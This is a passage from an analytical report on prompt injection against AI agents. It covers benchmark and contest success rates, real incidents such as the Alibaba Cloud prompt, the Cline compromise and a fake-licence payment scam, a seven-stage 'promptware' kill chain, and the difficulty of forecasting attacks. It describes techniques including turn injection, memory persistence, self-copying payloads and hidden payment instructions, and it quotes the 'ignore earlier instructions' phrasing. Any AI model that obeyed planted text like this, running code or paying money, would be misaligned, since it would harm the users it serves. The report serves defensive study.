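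In similar scenarios, old attacks by people no longer worked at all on GPT-5.6, while GPT-Red still found some that did. A developer that published only the replay results could make its model look invulnerable. Even the 4% figure may understate GPT-5.6's vulnerability, because OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train it, so GPT-Red's methods were familiar even though the scenarios were new. On the other hand, OpenAI ran the test without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

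OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also separates attacks by route. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model rarely failed when attacks came through the chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. Smaller models in the same family may be much more vulnerable. GPT-5.6-Luna, one such model, followed the instructions in 8 of the 43 real GitHub attacks in Nakibly and Babo's test.

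Attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded more often when the attacker was limited to one technique. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google's general adaptive attacker broke 40% of scenarios. When Google restricted it to turn injection, which disguises the payload as a new turn in the conversation, it broke 64%. The general attacker could also have used turn injection, but it evidently used too many of its attempts on other techniques. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker didn't focus on the right weakness.

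Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Damianakis and Psounis note that Anthropic and Google run the benchmark by replaying a fixed set of attacks from the contest. Gray Swan also gives developers the attacks that worked on their models so they can improve those models. A lower success rate for replayed attacks is therefore weaker evidence of resistance to injection than a lower rate for new attacks.

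Training a model to resist one kind of injection can make it more vulnerable to another. Anthropic found that teaching Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user pasted in. A benchmark that tested only tool results would have recorded an improvement.

### Changing the agent while keeping the model

Ideally, researchers would test whether more capable agents are at greater risk by changing one thing about an agent and keeping the rest the same. They could give the kettle-shopping agent the same planted sentence three times: first with search tools only, then with an email account, and finally with a payment service. Extra tools would increase the damage a successful attack could do, and if the model also obeyed the sentence more often, they would make attacks more likely to succeed. *Measuring Indirect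 Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) uses a study of 14 models to set out a method of this general kind, in which the attacker adapts and the tester isolates one variable.

The contest by Dziemian and colleagues comes near to this design, because it put most of the same models into all three types of agent. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-calling agents, 3.1% on agents that operate a computer and 2.5% on coding agents. But the order depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it called tools. Claude Opus 4.5 was also weaker at the computer, at 1.1% against 0.6%. (The paper names Opus 4.5 as the only exception to the rule that tool-calling agents were weakest, which its own figures for Gemini contradict.)

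However, each type of agent had its own scenarios and harmful goals, and participants chose where to spend their time. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents resisted attacks better because their scenarios came from real coding sessions and so looked more like the models' safety training. The contest is good evidence that a model's resistance in one kind of agent doesn't carry over to another, but it can't show that adding a tool makes a model easier to fool.

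In a cleaner comparison, the researchers replayed about 2,450 previously successful attacks against two variants of Kimi K2, an open model. Of these attacks, 30% worked on the variant that reasons before it answers, and 35% worked on the variant that doesn't. Among the roughly 30 models that Lakera compared on its b3 benchmark, those that reasoned were also more secure, while larger models weren't consistently safer than smaller ones. Lakera built b3 from attacks by players of its game *Gandalf: Agent Breaker*. Each test freezes an agent at the moment when the payload reaches the model, so b3 can compare models fairly but can't show what happens over a long task.

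General ability was also a poor guide to how well a model resisted attacks in the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a difficult science test, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the more able ones showed only a weak tendency to resist better, and with so few models this could easily be chance.

A weak model can look secure because it can't do what the attacker wants. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this by giving Qwen3.6-35B the attackers' goals as ordinary requests, up to 50 times each. The share of goals it completed at least once gives a rough upper limit on how many attacks could work. This limit rises as models improve, so an agent could become easier to exploit even if it is no easier to trick.

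Autonomy has received less attention. In one case, the Claude for Chrome bug, only the level of autonomy changed. Manifold rated the bug high severity by default but critical for users who had switched on the "Act without asking" mode, because the forged click then lets the agent read private data silently. The rating reflects the possible damage, and Manifold didn't compare success rates between the two modes.

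Another form of autonomy is permission to act on what the agent reads. Wang and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give the agent a complete task at the start, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction in outside text. Real users often give less definite tasks, such as setting up a project by following its configuration file. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, around five kinds of task like this and tested eight defences on it. None was secure, useful and fast all at once. Some refused so early that the agent couldn't finish complex tasks, and some tripled the cost of running the agent.

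Damianakis and Psounis found the same trade-off when they replayed successful AutoPI attacks against three defences that limit what an agent can do. Only 2.6% to 8.3% of the attacks still worked, but the defences also reduced the agent's success at its normal tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. They didn't let AutoPI adapt to the defences, and an attacker who did adapt would probably succeed more often.

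### Laboratory payloads and web payloads

The contest's success rates of 0.5 to 8.5% overlap with those from the 5,200 runs in which models summarised pages with real injections from the public web, but the contest defined success more strictly. Participants had to cause a specific harmful action and usually hide it as well, while in the summary runs, a summary that ended in random numbers could count as a success. Including every failed experiment also lowers the contest's average.

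A real attacker can experiment in private and publish only the payload that works, so the contest's successful attacks are the better comparison. Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of these on all their models. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and about half the time against the weakest models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked most often against the other models, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time depending on the model. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent runs on could start with attacks like these.

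Laboratory attackers have advantages that the kettle seller lacks. Contest participants saw the conversation before writing their payload and knew which tool call they needed. AutoPI has access to the user's task and gets feedback on whether each attempt worked. The seller has to guess what the shopper asked for, and most people who write web injections don't try to guess the user's request.

Dziemian and colleagues overstate their result when they call their rates an upper bound on agents' single-turn vulnerability, because GPT-Red later found more working attacks in the same contest's scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis are more careful, writing that AutoPI's success rates are neither an estimate of real-world risk nor an upper bound on what other attackers could achieve.

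Successful payloads could be simple. Half of those that AutoPI found by working through its list had 31 words or fewer. One worked against Qwen3.6-35B by imitating an error message with a suggested workaround, and another gave the whole instruction in French. Neither approach needs the familiar phrases that the web scans searched for, so payloads found on the web may look cruder than those from the laboratory partly because crude ones are easier to find.

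## How tactics change with tools, web access and longer tasks

According to Lakera's study of late 2025, attackers "adjust immediately" when models gain access to documents, tools or outside sources. That may be true, but the study covers only 30 days, and showing a change in tactics requires comparing at least two periods.

Researchers and security companies have described three changes in attackers' tactics: from typing prompts to planting them in content that agents read, from extracting text to causing actions, and from single instructions to attacks that persist or take several steps. All three are plausible, since an attacker can misuse a payment service only if the agent has access to one. But a new tactic can appear without replacing an old one, and reports of it can increase because more people use agents or more researchers are looking for it.

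### From typed prompts to content the agent reads

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection against a working product in February 2023, five months after Goodside's direct attacks on GPT-3. Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of the pages in their collection and found that 5,672 already contained a payload in October 2024. This is the earliest good evidence that other people were planting instructions in large numbers. Unit 42, Google and Forcepoint described similar pages about a year and a half later, so part of the apparent surge in 2026 was old text that few people had searched for.

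The fake advertisement, the cryptocurrency scam and the "Summarize with AI" buttons are the best evidence that people now plant text for gain. A more recent case involves Alibaba Cloud, a large cloud provider. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer had been using the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when some queries began to return a long block of English text instead of an answer. The text was a prompt for the AI agent to report the computer's login name, the project's repository address, the agent's task, its operating instructions and the tools it was allowed to use. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts.

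The attack reached an AI agent, since the company says the user was making the calls through one. The developer sent nothing back, and The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had. Alibaba's statement leaves little doubt that the behaviour occurred, although the evidence comes from one person's machine and another forum user couldn't reproduce it. The text appeared only when a request included the exact identifier of Alibaba's tool, so an ordinary web scan would have missed it.

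Nearly 60% of the attacks in Lakera's study were attempts to extract the system prompt. Alibaba asked for much the same information in a new way, through a tool result.

The evidence supports the claim that people now plant instructions as well as typing them, but it doesn't show that planted attacks are replacing typed ones. Showing that would require counts of both kinds of attack in the same applications over time, and no company has published such counts. Google's 32% rise covers only planted text, and Check Point's rise in long payloads doesn't show how the payloads arrived.

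### From extracting text to causing actions

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates the first real financial impact of such an attack to November 2024, when a player in a public game persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to transfer about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The game invited people to talk the agent into releasing its prize money, so this wasn't theft in the usual sense. The winning message, on the 482nd attempt, confused the agent about its tools. The case shows that a typed message can make an agent take an expensive action if enough people keep trying.

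If Adnan Khan's account is right, the compromise of Cline began with a prompt injection in a bug report, which makes it stronger evidence about real attackers. Zscaler found the clearest sign of an attempt to make agents spend money, a fake software licence with hidden payment instructions that make sense only for a reader that can pay. No agent is known to have paid outside Zscaler's own tests.

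Only about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected are instructions to steal data or run destructive commands, and many of those may be jokes. Someone can paste a file-deleting command into a website without knowing or caring whether any agent that reads it can run it.

Khodayari and colleagues nonetheless see signs that people tailor injections to an agent's abilities. In their collection, injections aimed at crawlers are mostly meant to spoil or restrict data collection, and those aimed at search tools are mostly meant to promote something. Those aimed at customer-support agents are more often meant to obtain secrets or run commands, which would make sense because a support agent may have access to customer records. However, the researchers inferred both the target and the objective from the same text. A request for secrets could be labelled "customer support" whatever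 kind of agent its writer had in mind, which would make the tailoring look stronger than it was.

Some attackers now plant text aimed at agents that can make payments or run code, but most of the planted text found so far is still meant to change what a model writes.

### What an attacker could earn

Google argues that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that indirect injection used to be a poor choice because even a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. A simple formula shows how tools could change this:

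profit = n·p·s·V − c

Here *n* is the number of agents that read the payload, *p* is the chance that an agent obeys, *s* is the share of agents with the tool the attacker needs, *V* is the gain from each success, and *c* is the cost of the attack.

Suppose that 10,000 agents read a scam page, each has a 0.6% chance of obeying it, and each payment is worth $5. The 0.6% is the rate at which closed models followed real injections when Khodayari and colleagues asked them to summarise pages. The $5 is the top of the range that Zscaler's Amit Banker considered small enough to escape notice. If 1% of the agents can make payments, the scammer can expect 0.6 payments, or $3 before costs. If 20% can, the scammer can expect 12 payments, or $60, from the same page.

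Injection tools advertised on criminal forums start at about $150 a month, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026), so even $60 wouldn't cover a subscription. To cover it, the scammer would need 25,000 agents to read the page each month if 20% could pay, or 500,000 if only 1% could.

But many scammers don't need to buy anything. The page Zscaler found also asks human visitors to pay, so the hidden instructions are a small addition to a site that could make money without them. If adding them costs almost nothing, an expected gain of $3 may be enough to justify it.

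The result also depends heavily on *p*. If the agents were spread evenly across the 26 models in Zscaler's test, four of which paid, about 15% would obey. With 20% of agents able to pay, the page would then earn about $1,540. That estimate is probably too high, because people may choose a more resistant model for an agent that handles money. The 0.6% figure may be too low, because it comes from a summarising test with mostly crude payloads, and a scam that looks like part of the user's task could succeed more often.

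The terms of the formula affect one another. Asking for $5,000 instead of $5 would raise *V* a thousandfold, but spending limits would stop many payments. Developers may also add stricter checks when they give an agent a payment tool, so *p* could fall as *s* rises. Proofpoint pointed out that deceiving people still works very well, so an injection has to cover its cost and also earn more than an ordinary phishing email.

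Memory can raise *V*, because one successful attack may influence an agent many times. The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons would gain future recommendations, even from agents without a payment tool.

### From single instructions to the promptware kill chain

In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger gave an early demonstration of a lasting attack. He showed that a web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that would make ChatGPT keep leaking data in later conversations.

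Brodt and colleagues argue that attacks like this are part of a larger change, in which prompt injection has grown into "promptware", or prompts that behave like malware. They describe seven stages that such an attack can pass through, adapting the "cyber kill chain" that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 for ordinary network break-ins. They applied their model to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

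| Stage | In the kettle example | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The page tool returns the seller's hidden text | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past a rule against recommending unknown sellers | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The agent follows an instruction to look through its tools and finds a payment service | 1 |
| Persistence | The agent saves the seller's text in its memory | 17 |
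| Command and control | The saved text sends the agent back to the seller's page for new orders | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The agent emails the text to a friend of the shopper, whose assistant reads it | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The agent buys the seller's kettle | 36 |

The attacker gains initial access through prompt injection. Privilege escalation usually means jailbreaking the model, but the attacker can skip this step if the request looks harmless enough for the model to carry out without a jailbreak.

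Attackers in an ordinary break-in do reconnaissance first, as when Binance's attackers learned the names of its engineers, but in promptware it comes after the injection. The injected prompt makes the model find out what the attacker can reach. Most attackers in the collection already knew which product they were targeting, so they could write the later steps in advance.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways that injected text can persist. In the weaker form, it stays in an email or document and takes effect only when the agent retrieves it again. In the stronger form, it enters the agent's memory, so the harness adds it to every later conversation, whatever the user asks about.

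Command and control lets the attacker change the agent's instructions after the attack has begun. It requires persistence and an agent that fetches text from the internet. In October 2024, Rehberger planted a memory that made ChatGPT keep checking a GitHub page for new instructions. In the other example, from January 2026, an attack made Microsoft Copilot repeatedly fetch instructions from the attacker's server, but only within one session.

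Lateral movement can mean reaching another application on the same device or spreading to other people. The first worm in the collection, Morris II, targeted email assistants in March 2024. It made an assistant copy its malicious text into outgoing emails, where other assistants could read it and do the same.

None of the cases has more than five stages. The number with at least four rises from none of the three cases in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in the last period, which makes 22 in all. (The paper's abstract gives a slightly lower figure, at least 21.)

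### Who carried out the 22 longer attacks

Researchers, including academics, security companies and independent testers, carried out all 22 attacks, and none was a criminal attack on an unsuspecting user. Freysa is the collection's only clear case of someone outside research taking money from an agent. It has three stages and is not among the 22.

Half of the 22 cases also come from two research programmes. Rehberger produced eight, and teams that included Ben Nassi, who co-wrote the kill chain paper, produced three. A trend in half the cases could therefore reflect what those two programmes chose to work on.

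Publication habits would push the trend in the same direction. In 2023, a researcher could make news by getting a chatbot to leak a conversation, but by 2025 that result was familiar, and a new demonstration needed a worm or a poisoned memory to stand out. Timing also matters, since eight of the 36 cases date from August 2025, when the security industry held its big annual conferences, and Rehberger published four of those eight.

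Some of the extra stages depend on how Brodt and colleagues label the cases. They count a malicious email as persistent if it stays in a mailbox the assistant can retrieve it from, even if the attack uses it only once. Without this weaker kind of persistence, 17 cases would still have four or more stages, but the share of such cases would fall from 58% to 42% in 2024 and from 71% to 57% in the last period. With either count, the increase between the two periods could be due to chance in a collection this small.

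The ideas are also older than the dates suggest. Brodt and colleagues count only three attack stages in the 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, although that paper had already outlined attacks through stored memory. Once companies added such features, researchers could demonstrate longer attacks on real products. This is good evidence that new capabilities create new opportunities for attack, but it doesn't show that criminals use them.

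In August 2026, Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL published a simulation of six coding agents working together. Malicious text spread between them through the editable system prompt files that agents use to carry information between sessions, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026).

Outside research, the best evidence of persistence comes from companies' "Summarize with AI" buttons, which needed only one click and one saved sentence. The Cline compromise of February 2026 comes closest to a criminal attack with several stages, although the attacker needed the model only at the beginning. It happened just after the period that Brodt and colleagues covered, but they might have counted four stages: an injected bug report, an agent that ran forbidden code, a tampered release system and an unauthorised product.

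Multi-step attacks through prompts are therefore well established as something researchers can do. There isn't yet good evidence that criminals do them regularly.

### What has stayed the same

Much of the wording has barely changed. The fake DeBank page that Zscaler reported in July 2026 told models to ignore their earlier instructions, as Goodside did in September 2022. Nearly all the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' web collection are just as blunt, but they were found by searching for familiar phrases, which was bound to turn up text like that. The payment scam that Zscaler reported is an exception because it poses as a step in the user's task.

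Attackers also keep using stolen passwords and tokens when they can get them. The thieves at Binance used a stolen deployment token, and intruders tried to take keys from LiteLLM decoys. Brodt and colleagues give the theft of about $100,000 in cryptocurrency from an AI agent called AIXBT in March 2025 as an example of promptware. One of the two news reports they cite has a headline about someone scamming the agent, but the other attributes the loss to unauthorised access to its dashboard. If the second report is right, the thief had the agent's controls and didn't need to fool the model.

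This preference makes sense because a valid token works almost every time, while an injection may fail hundreds of times before one succeeds. Even researchers usually switch methods once an injection lets them run code on a computer. Brodt and colleagues found that most attacks that get this far use conventional malware to keep control, so the injection replaces only the first step of an ordinary break-in.

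### Changed tactics or greater exposure

The highest level of evidence differs a lot between capabilities.

| What the agent can do | Tactic | Highest level in researchers' tests | Highest level elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read web pages | Hidden promotion or disruption | Compliance | Attempt, with delivery very likely |
| Read tool results | Requests for local data and instructions | Compliance | Delivery, at Alibaba Cloud |
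| Make payments | Fake software licence | Compliance | Attempt, apart from the Freysa game |
| Run code | Instruction in a bug report | Compliance | Harm, if Khan is right about Cline |
| Save memories | Notes that favour a company | Compliance | Attempt |
| Send text to other agents | Instructions that copy themselves | Compliance | None known |

Each tactic requires the capability listed beside it, so this pattern would appear even if attackers' preferences had not changed. Agents may just be doing more work where they can be attacked.

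Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send chatbots 10 million messages in a year and agents read 1 million web pages. If one in every 10,000 messages and one in every 10,000 pages contains an attack, there are 1,000 direct attacks and 100 indirect ones, so 9% of attacks are indirect. If agents read 10 million pages the next year and nothing else changes, there are 1,000 attacks of each kind, and the indirect share rises to 50%.

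If a security company's customers had agents that began reading ten times as many pages, they would face ten times as many indirect injection attacks, even if the attack rates per message and per page hadn't changed. The company could then report that attackers had moved to indirect injection. The increase would matter to its customers, but it wouldn't be evidence that attackers had changed their methods.

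More people looking for attacks can have a similar effect. The number of cases in Brodt and colleagues' collection rises from three in 2023 to 21 in the last 13 months, when security companies also began hunting for web injections. The companies' own articles can add false matches. For example, Unit 42's report on web injections opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the examples below, and a careless scan could count both the instruction and the examples as injections.

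Some attackers have changed their tactics in ways that greater exposure and extra searching can't explain. Nobody would have had a reason to write step-by-step payment instructions for an agent before agents could pay, or to plant a note in an assistant without a memory. There are too few known cases to say how many attackers have made these changes.

A guardrail vendor could measure the change more directly by finding customers who gave an agent a new tool, such as a payment service, and counting the attacks aimed at that tool per 1,000 pages read, before and after the change. Similar customers whose agents didn't get the tool would show how much attacks had risen anyway. The vendor would have to use the same detector throughout and exclude its own test attacks. A larger rise among the first group would suggest that attackers had noticed the tool and targeted it. If both groups saw the same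 rise, attackers might still be writing attacks for payment agents in general, without knowing which agents can pay.

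## What observed attacks can and cannot forecast

For a company that plans to give its shopping agent a payment service, past attacks are a fairly good guide to the kinds of attack the agent will meet. They are a poor guide to how many attacks there will be, and a worse one to how much those attacks could cost.

### What past attacks are good for predicting

Researchers who attack an agent usually keep trying until something works, while most people who plant injections on the web put in much less effort. Khodayari and colleagues traced 95% of the injections they studied to 54 templates, and the closed models in their test followed real injections in only 0.6% of runs. In Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios against a mid-sized open model. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks differed. But a company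 that planned only around the laboratory rate would be preparing for a kind of persistent attacker that it will rarely face.

Real attacks also include tactics that researchers might not think to test. Marketing departments were among the first to plant notes in assistants' memories, which someone who studies criminals probably wouldn't have guessed. Tactics that take little effort can also show up early. Unit 42 listed the running-shoe site four months before Zscaler exposed the payment scam behind it. The warning was easy to miss because the site was one of twelve cases, and several of the others looked more alarming.

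Short-term forecasts are possible for the public web. Most of the archived pages with a payload in October 2025 already had one three months earlier, so if the pattern holds, most of the payloads that a scan finds next March are online now. The new payloads may matter more, though, because a scammer who wants to exploit a new payment tool has to write a new one.

### Attacks that nobody records

A guardrail's log leaves out the attacks that the guardrail missed, so the most successful attacks are the least likely to appear in the data. Investigators who respond to break-ins do see successful attacks, but only those that did enough damage for the victim to notice and call for help.

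Two parts of the same company can therefore see very different activity. Google scanned the web up to February 2026 and found mostly pranks and experiments. In March, Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, was responding to numerous break-ins linked to a criminal group called UNC6780 or TeamPCP. According to Mandiant (2026), the group used more than half a dozen methods to exploit AI tools and open-source software, including prompt injections that manipulated coding assistants and LLM-based security scanners. The group attacked software supply chains, and a scan of web pages would miss instructions hidden in software packages.

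Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can give a rough idea of how many attacks two research teams have both missed. Unit 42 described twelve cases in detail and Forcepoint described ten. If the PayPal page is the only one on both lists, Forcepoint found one twelfth of Unit 42's cases, and the estimated total is:

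12 × 10 ÷ 1 = 120

One more shared page would cut the estimate to 60, so this total is very unreliable. The method also assumes that each team found its cases independently and at random. But both teams chose cases that would interest readers, so the same pages were likely to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low.

### Compounding two measurements

Google's scan found a 32% rise in malicious injections over three months. If that rate continued, there would be about three times as many after a year:

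1.32⁴ ≈ 3.04

Check Point Research reported a fivefold rise in detections of long payloads over two months. Compounded over a year, this gives:

5⁶ = 15,625

Detections had almost reached 1% of prompts in May 2026. If they kept growing fivefold every two months, they would reach 100% in about 5.7 months. That pace could not have lasted until November 2026, because every prompt would then have been a long malicious payload.

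Neither company published these projections, but readers can easily make them from the headlines. A curve that levels off below 100% would avoid the impossible result but wouldn't improve the forecast. If the odds that a prompt contained a detected payload rose fivefold every two months, the share would still pass 99% within a year.

Two measurements can't show whether growth is steady. A 32% rise could be the start of sustained growth or a one-time jump.

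Small counts make this worse. Suppose Google's scans found 34 malicious sites and then 45, a 32% rise. If each site is independent and the two scans are separate samples, a 95% confidence interval for the three-month change runs from a 15% fall to a 107% rise. Compounded over a year, the range runs from a fall of almost half to an eighteenfold increase. Many sites would appear in both scans, which would narrow the range, but some owners have several sites, which would widen it. By the same calculation, the first scan would have to find about 90 sites to distinguish a 32% rise from no change.

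Check Point probably has far more detections than that, so chance is less of a concern. But its mix of customers may have changed, and so may its detector's false alarm rate. Suppose a guardrail company flags 0.1% of prompts from customers with chatbots and 2% of prompts from customers with agents. If agents supply 5% of all prompts, the company flags about 0.2% overall. If it signs up more customers with agents and their share of prompts grows to 47%, it flags about 1%. The overall rate has risen fivefold, although neither group is attacked more often. This change in customers can't push the rate above 2%, but a forecast that compounds the monthly growth would eventually exceed that limit.

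### What zero cases means

Finding no attacks is also easy to misread. Suppose a company examines 10,000 agent sessions and finds none in which the agent obeyed a planted instruction. If the true rate is *p* and the sessions are independent, the chance of finding no cases is:

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

The chance of finding no cases is 5% when the rate, *p*, is about 0.03%. At any higher rate, the company would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from zero to 0.03%, or between zero and 30,000 cases across 100 million sessions.

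If *n* sessions contain no cases, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the company would have to examine 3 million sessions and find none.

The limit rises if the company can't recognise every case. If it would notice only one obeyed instruction in five, the limit for 10,000 sessions is 0.15%, or 150,000 cases in 100 million. The limit also rises if the sessions aren't independent. If the 10,000 sessions came from 100 customers, and each customer's agents kept reading the same few pages, they might provide little more information than 100 independent sessions. The limit would then be about 3%.

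The same arithmetic applies to test results. Four of the models that Nakibly and Babo tested followed none of the 43 GitHub attacks. If those attacks are typical of what an agent would meet on GitHub, each model could still have a failure rate of up to about 6.7%. We can't calculate a limit for the fake software licence that Zscaler found, because nobody knows how many agents visited the page.

### A few payloads and one enormous theft

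Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 injections that tried to steal data, on 10 hosts. That is too few to establish a trend, especially since one owner can fill a whole site with copies of an injection. In the same data, a single host has 1,262 injections telling the model to send the user to another website. If that owner had asked for passwords instead, there would have been 1,275 data-theft injections, about 98 times as many.

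Counting hosts would reduce the jump to a change from 10 to 11, but even 10 independent hosts are too few to measure growth. If the average number of hosts per scan were constant, a count of 10 would be compatible with an average anywhere from about 5 to 18. A later scan could easily find half or twice as many hosts even if attackers' behavior hadn't changed.

Losses are harder still to forecast because one theft can be larger than all the others combined. The two earlier cryptocurrency losses involving agents, at Freysa and AIXBT, totaled about $147,000, and the Binance theft was about 43,000 times that amount. Any total for thefts in which an agent or AI tool played a part therefore depends almost entirely on whether it includes Binance. A prompt injection could one day cause a loss on that scale, but the earlier cases provide no basis for estimating how likely that is.

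Even a longer record, with every loss recorded correctly, can give a badly wrong estimate of average losses. Suppose that small attacks cost $10 million every year, and that there is also a 5% chance each year of a $5 billion theft. The average annual loss is then $260 million. But there is a 77% chance that five years will pass without a large theft, and an analyst would then estimate the average at $10 million, which is 26 times too low. If one large theft did happen in those five years, the estimate would be about $1 billion, which is nearly four times too high.

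The damage from an attack also depends on the agent's tools, so an analyst would have to predict how many agents will be able to spend money or run code. That number depends more on product launches than on attackers.

### When attackers respond to defences

Attackers can read the same reports as defenders. If filters started blocking the common web templates, determined attackers would change the wording.

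This can make attacks appear to fall when they haven't. Suppose attackers send 1,000 payloads a month and a guardrail catches 900. Attackers then switch to a new method for half of their payloads, and the guardrail catches that method only 10% of the time. It now catches 450 of the old kind and 50 of the new, or 500 in all. The company reports a 44% fall in attacks, but the number getting through has risen from 100 to 500.

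Defenders' reactions can also make a sound forecast turn out wrong. If a warning about payment scams persuades developers to require a person's approval for every purchase, the scams may never become profitable. A critic could then call the warning exaggerated, and it would be hard to prove otherwise.

### How long criminals take to use published research

Researchers usually demonstrate an attack before criminals are known to use it, so published research might serve as an early warning. The time between the two has varied widely so far.

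| Method | Public demonstration | First known use outside research | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a web page | February 2023 | October 2024 or earlier | At most 20 months |
| Notes planted in an assistant's memory | September 2024 | February 2026 or earlier | At most 17 months |
| Instruction in a bug report to Cline's agent | February 2026 | Eight days later, if Khan is right | Eight days |
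| Text that copies itself between email assistants | March 2024 | None known by December 2026 | At least 33 months |

The first two delays are upper limits because people may have used the methods before anyone noticed. The last delay hasn't ended, and leaving it out of an average would make criminals look faster than they are, because the average would include only methods they had adopted.

The delay at Cline was probably short because Khan had already shown how to attack that particular product, which left little work to do. A scammer who reads about memory attacks in general still has to find a target, write a payload and work out how to make money from it. Public instructions for attacking a working system are therefore a more urgent warning than a new class of attack. Most demonstrations never lead to real attacks, often because the product's maker fixes the flaw first.

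Google's scan found almost none of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published, which Google took as a sign that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale". Later reports give some indication of how long that delay lasted. Mandiant places UNC6780's injections in March 2026, a month after the scan's last snapshot. Reports between July and October covered the payment scam that Zscaler described, the injection tools that Proofpoint saw for sale and the phishing emails aimed at assistants.

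Mandiant also describes a damaging attack in which the attacker hijacked an active coding-assistant session on a developer's computer at a software company. The assistant recommended a package the attacker had poisoned. Once someone accepted the recommendation, the attacker installed a password stealer, took GitHub access tokens, and released the Shai-Hulud worm into about 100 of the company's internal repositories, where it stole passwords and source code. The attacker then poisoned one of the company's own packages, and another employee installed it.

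Mandiant's account does not establish why the assistant recommended the package. Planted text could have caused it, someone who controlled the session could have typed the request, or the assistant could have picked the package by itself. The case is good evidence that a coding assistant can help an attacker cause harm, but weaker evidence that criminals have adopted the injection methods researchers published.

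These reports make it hard to argue that criminals are ignoring prompt injection. But none of them repeats Google's scan, so they don't show that Google was wrong about the web in February or that data-theft prompts have become common there since.

### How ordinary security predicts exploitation

Security teams already have a forecasting system for ordinary software flaws, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. EPSS estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a published flaw with a CVE number in the next 30 days, and it updates these estimates daily.

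EPSS uses a statistical model that learns from records of which past flaws attackers went on to target, collected by sensors on many networks. The model considers features such as who made the software, how old the flaw is and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. Anyone can check the scores later. If they are accurate, attackers should target about 10 of every 100 flaws that EPSS gave a 10% chance.

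The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a simpler list called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and a clear fix. Security teams use the list to decide what to patch first because past exploitation is a good reason to expect more, although the list contains no forecasts.

Both systems work for conventional bugs in agent software, such as the flaw in Langflow, but not well for an agent's tendency to obey planted text, which often has no CVE number and no complete fix. A payload's chance of success also depends on the model, the tools and the user's task. That chance can change suddenly when a provider updates the model, whereas a flaw in a particular version of a program stays the same for as long as people run that version.

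Forecasters of attacks on agents also have far less data to learn from. EPSS covers hundreds of thousands of software flaws, and every month adds a new outcome for each. Researchers could try something similar with MITRE's ATLAS by asking each quarter whether attackers had used each of its 29 agent-specific entries against a working product. That would give 116 outcomes a year, and nobody would know the answer for many of them.

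Even a good version of this system would predict only attempted attacks. EPSS estimates whether someone will try to exploit a flaw, so a company that wants to estimate its likely losses also has to consider what the flaw would let an intruder do.

### What companies and agencies expect

Nearly all published forecasts predict more attacks, though for different reasons. Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026*, published in November 2025, predicted that prompt injection would rise significantly in 2026 and that attackers would move from demonstrations to "large-scale data exfiltration and sabotage campaigns". Its reasons were that powerful models were easy to obtain, more businesses were building them into their work, and the attacks cost little and paid well.

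When Google's security researchers published their web scan in April, they thought injection had been a poor choice for attackers until then. They expected it to grow because more capable agents made better targets and attackers were using their own agents to cut costs. If they were right, injection was a worse choice for criminals in November than Google Cloud had suggested.

The November forecast was probably right about the direction. Known criminal use has increased, although more people were also looking for it. By early December 2026 there was no good public evidence of the large-scale campaigns that the forecast predicted, unless one counts supply chain attacks in which injection was one method among several. The forecast didn't define "large-scale", so its supporters and critics could both claim to be right.

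Proofpoint predicted more specifically in July that organisations were likely to see injections in calendar invitations and malicious advertisements within months. It expected criminals to adopt these methods as more AI applications worth attacking appeared. The October phishing campaign fits the general expectation, but it used email rather than calendar invitations or advertisements.

Official agencies have been more careful. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the spread of AI systems would almost certainly give attackers more opportunities. British intelligence assessments use "almost certainly" for a probability of about 95% or more, but this prediction is about opportunities and could come true without any successful attack. In December 2025, the centre's David C warned of a wave of breaches like the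 one that followed SQL injection if developers build AI into their products without planning for prompt injection. His warning is a reason to design agents carefully, but it doesn't include a date or a number.

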